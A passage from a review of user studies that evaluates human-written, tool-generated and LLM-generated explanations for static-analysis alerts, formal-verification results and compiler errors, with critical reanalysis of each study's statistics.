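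*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of SAFE, an add-on for the programming environment IntelliJ IDEA. An ordinary analyser finds the possible faults, and a language model only explains them.

In the first study, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of alerts about small web programs and judged whether each alert was real. Each participant judged some alerts with explanations by GPT-4 and others with the standard output of Qodana, an analyser without model-written explanations. Half of them saw the GPT-4 explanations first, and the other half saw the Qodana output first.

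| Group | Correct with SAFE | Correct with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Used SAFE first | 52% | 56% |
| Used Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

Neither group did significantly better with one tool than with the other, but one group scored about twice as high overall. Johnson and colleagues attribute this gap to the order in which the groups used the tools. Order doesn't easily explain it, though, because each group did only slightly better with its second tool. The ten people in the higher-scoring group may have been better at the task.

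The participants still liked the explanations. On a six-point scale, they rated SAFE 4.24 on average and Qodana 3.45, and 13 of the 20 preferred SAFE. Their main complaint was about the length of the explanations.

Some explanations also presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities. Johnson and colleagues blame the fixed structure the model had to follow, which probably left little room for saying that nothing was wrong. The model also received only the alert, a piece of the code and some context. If a safeguard like the digit check on line 15 of the database program had been in another file, the model would have had no information about it.

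In the second study, 19 people from industry and research tried a later version at a workshop. They liked following untrusted data through the code step by step, but they wanted a very short summary at the top and example fixes based on their own project. They said that a developer given a generic example still has to work out how it applies.

Six of them filled in a survey and rated the tool 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 and 3.8 on two questions about trust. The most experienced respondent gave the lowest mark for usefulness and the highest for trust. This person trusted the analyser behind the explanations, but said that people often lack the motivation even to start on a thousand alerts.

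*SWIRL* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) presents a tool that addresses that problem without a language model. The tool groups alerts that share a feature, such as a call to the same function, and adjusts the groups as the user marks alerts as interesting or not. Fourteen participants reported more confidence with the tool than with a plain list (3.4 against 2.6 out of 5). They also gave better descriptions of what the uninteresting alerts had in common. The study didn't measure whether they fixed more faults.

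### Tying the explanation to the code

After the workshop, Johnson and colleagues rebuilt SAFE. The new version uses an agent that must look up the analyser's rule and read the flagged code before it writes anything. For the database alert, it would read the rule on SQL injection and the code at both ends of the path, lines 12 and 23. It could also search the project for safeguards. The agent is not allowed to change the code or overrule the analyser.

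The explanation starts with one sentence, followed by short sections on what the problem is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. Readers can open a longer account if they want one. Each step of the data's path has its own explanation and a link to the line of code.

In the third study, 24 participants used both the earlier and the redesigned version. Fourteen of them had never used a security analyser. With each version, participants had up to 15 minutes to assess five alerts, some real and some false, from an unpublished Java web application. The order of the versions and the choice of alerts varied between participants. For each alert, they said whether it was real and described a fix, but they didn't have to change the code.

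| Measure | Earlier version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Time per alert | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

The improvement in fixes is the most important result here, but it is less firm than the paper's summary suggests. Two coders placed each proposal on one of four levels: correct, partly correct, incorrect or no fix. With the redesigned version, the odds of a higher level were 2.6 times as great. The 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. The paper's abstract presents 2.6 as the increase in the odds of a *correct* fix. The percentages in the table give a slightly higher figure for that:

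(0.41 ÷ 0.59) ÷ (0.19 ÷ 0.81) ≈ 3.0

The comparison covers only 64 real faults, so the whole difference comes to about seven proposals.

The coders also counted a proposal as correct if it repeated the fix the tool had suggested. Some participants may therefore have scored better because the new version stated its fix more clearly, rather than because they understood the fault better. A clearly stated fix would still be useful in practice, as long as it is correct.

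Both versions contained model-written explanations, so the experiment shows at most that some explanations work better than others. Only the screenshot study compared explanations with an analyser's plain output, and people's verdicts were no better with the explanations.

### Why the result on verdicts is uninformative

Johnson and colleagues call their result on verdicts "uninformative". It doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, because a real improvement of several points could easily go unnoticed. Participants gave only 124 of the 240 possible verdicts, and each typically gave two or three per version. Someone who judges two alerts can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so individual scores vary widely. The choice of alerts also mattered more than the choice of tool, with 41% of verdicts correct on one set and 64% on the other.

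The time limit was too short, because five alerts would take nearly 18 minutes at the median of 3.5 minutes each. Participants spent a median of 5.1 minutes on the first alert of a set and 1.2 minutes on the fourth, which suggests that they spent much of their time getting to know the material.

It is also unclear which part of the redesign helped, because the layout, the content, the way of revealing detail and the method of generating explanations all changed together. To separate them, the researchers would have had to show the new text in the old layout and the old text in the new one. They decided against this because it would have taken about twice as many sessions or participants. Participants asked about this in interviews mostly credited the organisation of the text, such as the fixed sections and short summary, rather than how the tool produced it. If they are right, the agent's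 reading of the code may have contributed little, but people are not very good at identifying what helped them.

Trust in the tool's assessments hardly changed, rising by 0.04 on a five-point scale. In the interviews, six participants said the links and markings in the code increased their confidence. Two others said these features made the work easier but did not make the verdict more believable. Twenty of the 24 participants wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

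The trust rating may have stayed flat because trust rose in correct explanations and fell in false ones, which would not be a bad sign. The experiment can't show whether this happened.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, an industrial study, reports a much larger time saving. It says that models' explanations cut the average time reviewers needed to validate an alert from about 10 minutes to about 3, and that explanations with some inaccuracies still helped. But a reviewer who believes an explanation that wrongly dismisses a real bug also finishes sooner, so the saving is valuable only if the verdicts stay as accurate as before.

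### Dafny students with and without a model

The largest measured gain comes from a study in which the model could do much of the work itself. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students at the University of Porto two Dafny problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree. In one part of each problem, the students wrote a method to fit a given contract, and in the other they wrote both the contract and the code from an English description.

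The students had 30 minutes per problem and could run Dafny's verifier throughout. Each student could use GPT-4.1 for one of the problems, and the researchers varied which problem that was and whether it came first. They marked the work out of 20.

| | With the model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 17.39 | 9.36 |
| Students who passed | 14 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Average mark, contract given | 19.52 | 9.90 |
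| Average mark, contract to be written | 15.26 | 8.82 |

The average gain was 8.03 marks, with a 95% interval from 4.59 to 11.47. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.04, which doesn't match its averages. Only one student did worse with the model.

These marks include partial credit, so they don't mean that the proofs were complete. Seven students got a fully verified solution without much editing of their own on the part with a given contract, but only two did on the part where they had to write the contract.

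The experiment also can't separate the effect of explanations from that of ready-made code. Explanations may have helped, since 12 students pasted Dafny's error messages into their prompts, a total of 43 times. One thanked the model after learning that the answer was to strengthen the invariants, which is also the repair for the counting loop. But students could have pasted in an error message, copied the corrected code and ignored the explanation. The LeanSide students whom Guo and colleagues observed had no chatbot to copy code from.

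### Prompting and over-reliance

Carreira and colleagues compared the five students who scored highest when using the model with the five who scored lowest. Three of the top five asked about one part of the problem at a time, compared with one of the bottom five. All of the top five gave the model the full definition of the data structure. One low scorer kept leaving out necessary code, so the model's answers relied on guesses about that code.

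Steering the model towards a particular approach often made things worse. One student kept asking for lemmas after the model had got stuck, and the answers became more and more convoluted. Another student asked the narrower question of which variable could replace the one causing the error. The model named the right variable but couldn't make the change correctly, so the student made it by hand.

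Carreira and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how students prompt. With so few students, it is hard to separate the effect of good prompting from that of knowing Dafny well, which would also help a student write a precise question. Luck played a part too. One of the top five students pasted in the whole file with the words "solve this" and got a correct solution to both parts. Another student got a correct answer from a similar prompt, but didn't realise it was correct and started asking for changes.

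Some students showed signs of relying too much on the model. Six never edited its code, including three of the bottom five but only one of the top five. One student wrote no code without the model and scored 0. That student then scored 19 with it, but had little confidence in the result. Another, who was tired, reported trusting the model strongly because it had fixed the mistakes immediately.

Of the five students who passed without the model, four said they used models for Dafny only sometimes or rarely. The published figures imply that this was true of only three of the other nine. Frequent use may have kept some students from learning, or students who found Dafny hard may have turned to models more often. The researchers did not test the students again later without a model, so the study doesn't show whether those who used it learned anything.

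A strong model doesn't guarantee better work in every formal language. Carreira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students wrote formal specifications using the B-method. Access to ChatGPT did not make their specifications more correct, and the students who relied on it less did better.

### Counterexample explanations at Bosch

Explanations generated without a language model can help engineers. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that ordinary software assembles from a model checker's output. The participants were 13 Bosch engineers with some knowledge of formal methods.

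The task involved systems built from several components. If every component meets its own requirements, the whole system should meet its requirement too. When it doesn't, the model checker returns a counterexample, and the engineer has to find the requirements that don't fit together.

The engineers first worked from the raw output for a simple airbag system and then, within about two weeks, from an explanation for a power-steering system. The explanation named the components involved and stated the conflicting requirements in readable English. It also marked the faulty state in the counterexample, where a variable was `Passive`, and gave the expected value, `Master`.

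| Task | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Find all inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Find all inconsistent requirements | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Give the reason for the inconsistency | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Propose a correct fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The explanation names the components and requirements, so the first two rows partly test whether the engineers could read it. The last row is better evidence, because the explanation contained no fix. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone saw the raw output first and there was no control group. But the benefit probably looked smaller because the power-steering system was harder and the researchers had highlighted the relevant requirements in the raw output.

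All 13 engineers agreed that explanations like these helped them understand inconsistencies and saved time. But only four were inclined to use the approach in their own project, five were not, and four had no opinion. The main objection was that it didn't fit their existing tools.

### Compiler errors explained by GPT-4 and by hand

Compiler error messages, like those from verifiers, are short and technical. In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) had 106 first-year students repair six short C programs. For each program, a student saw the standard compiler message, a GPT-4 explanation or a message that Santos wrote. The table shows how the median repair time changed compared with the standard message.

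| Fault | GPT-4 explanation | Handwritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment written backwards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Constant defined with the wrong keyword | No clear difference | 44 seconds faster |
| Reserved word used as a name | 29 seconds faster | 63 seconds faster |
| Missing parameter | 15 seconds slower | No clear difference |
| Missing curly brace | No clear difference | 122 seconds faster |
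| New value given to a constant | No clear difference | 53 seconds faster |

The handwritten messages also beat GPT-4's explanations in four tasks. (The paper reports four in its results but five in its conclusion.) On a five-point scale, students rated GPT-4's explanations 0.69 points higher than the compiler's messages, and the handwritten messages 1.27 points higher than the compiler's.

Santos and Becker found no major errors in GPT-4's explanations, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The explanations proposed the same repairs as the handwritten messages and included the corrected program. But they were long and began with the compiler's original message, so some students may have stopped reading there. A handwritten message named the error, showed the faulty line and suggested a repair. Santos had also prepared the faulty programs, so the handwritten messages could be based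 on exactly what was wrong.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but a later experiment had a similar outcome, though with a small model. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite Python's error messages and gave 103 people one faulty program each. People found the rewritten messages less demanding to read, but the differences in repairs were not statistically significant. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people who fixed the program within three attempts:

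| Message | All participants | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Python message | 21 of 35 | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 |
| Short, practical rewrite | 25 of 35 | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 |
| Longer rewrite with more background | 24 of 33 | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 |

Moraru and colleagues stress that favourable ratings did not come with better performance. However, people who saw a rewritten message succeeded 11 to 13 percentage points more often overall, though the groups are too small to tell whether this was chance. The paper also cites a large randomised study in which GPT-written messages reduced the number of repeated attempts.

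### Which features helped?

The handwritten compiler messages had the clearest measured advantage. They combined expert wording, brevity and an exact location, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

Pointing to the right place in the code probably helps. For one of the four Python programs, the standard message pointed to the wrong line and both rewrites pointed to the right one. Three of nine people repaired that program with the standard message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewrite. These numbers are very small, but the engineers at Bosch also rated the marking of the faulty state among the most helpful features. In the SAFE experiment, 12 of the 16 people with usable records opened explanations of individual steps, and 11 jumped from a step to the code.

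The case for short summaries is based more on preference. Only six of those 16 people opened SAFE's longer account, so the short version seems to have satisfied most of them. Students said the handwritten compiler messages were the right length 88% of the time. In the Python experiment, however, the longer rewrite did about as well as the short one overall. Its extra background was intended for less skilled participants, but they seem to have gained nothing from it.

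Several other benefits are supported only by ratings, including SAFE's better usability, the time Bosch engineers felt they had saved, and the extra confidence of people who used grouped alerts. None of these experiments tested arguments for and against a diagnosis, although such arguments gave some help to people judging exam answers.

These results favour starting the explanation of the request-and-acknowledge trace with one sentence on how `busy` delayed `ack` and a link to the code that sets `busy`. An engineer who needed more detail could then open a longer description of the circuit.
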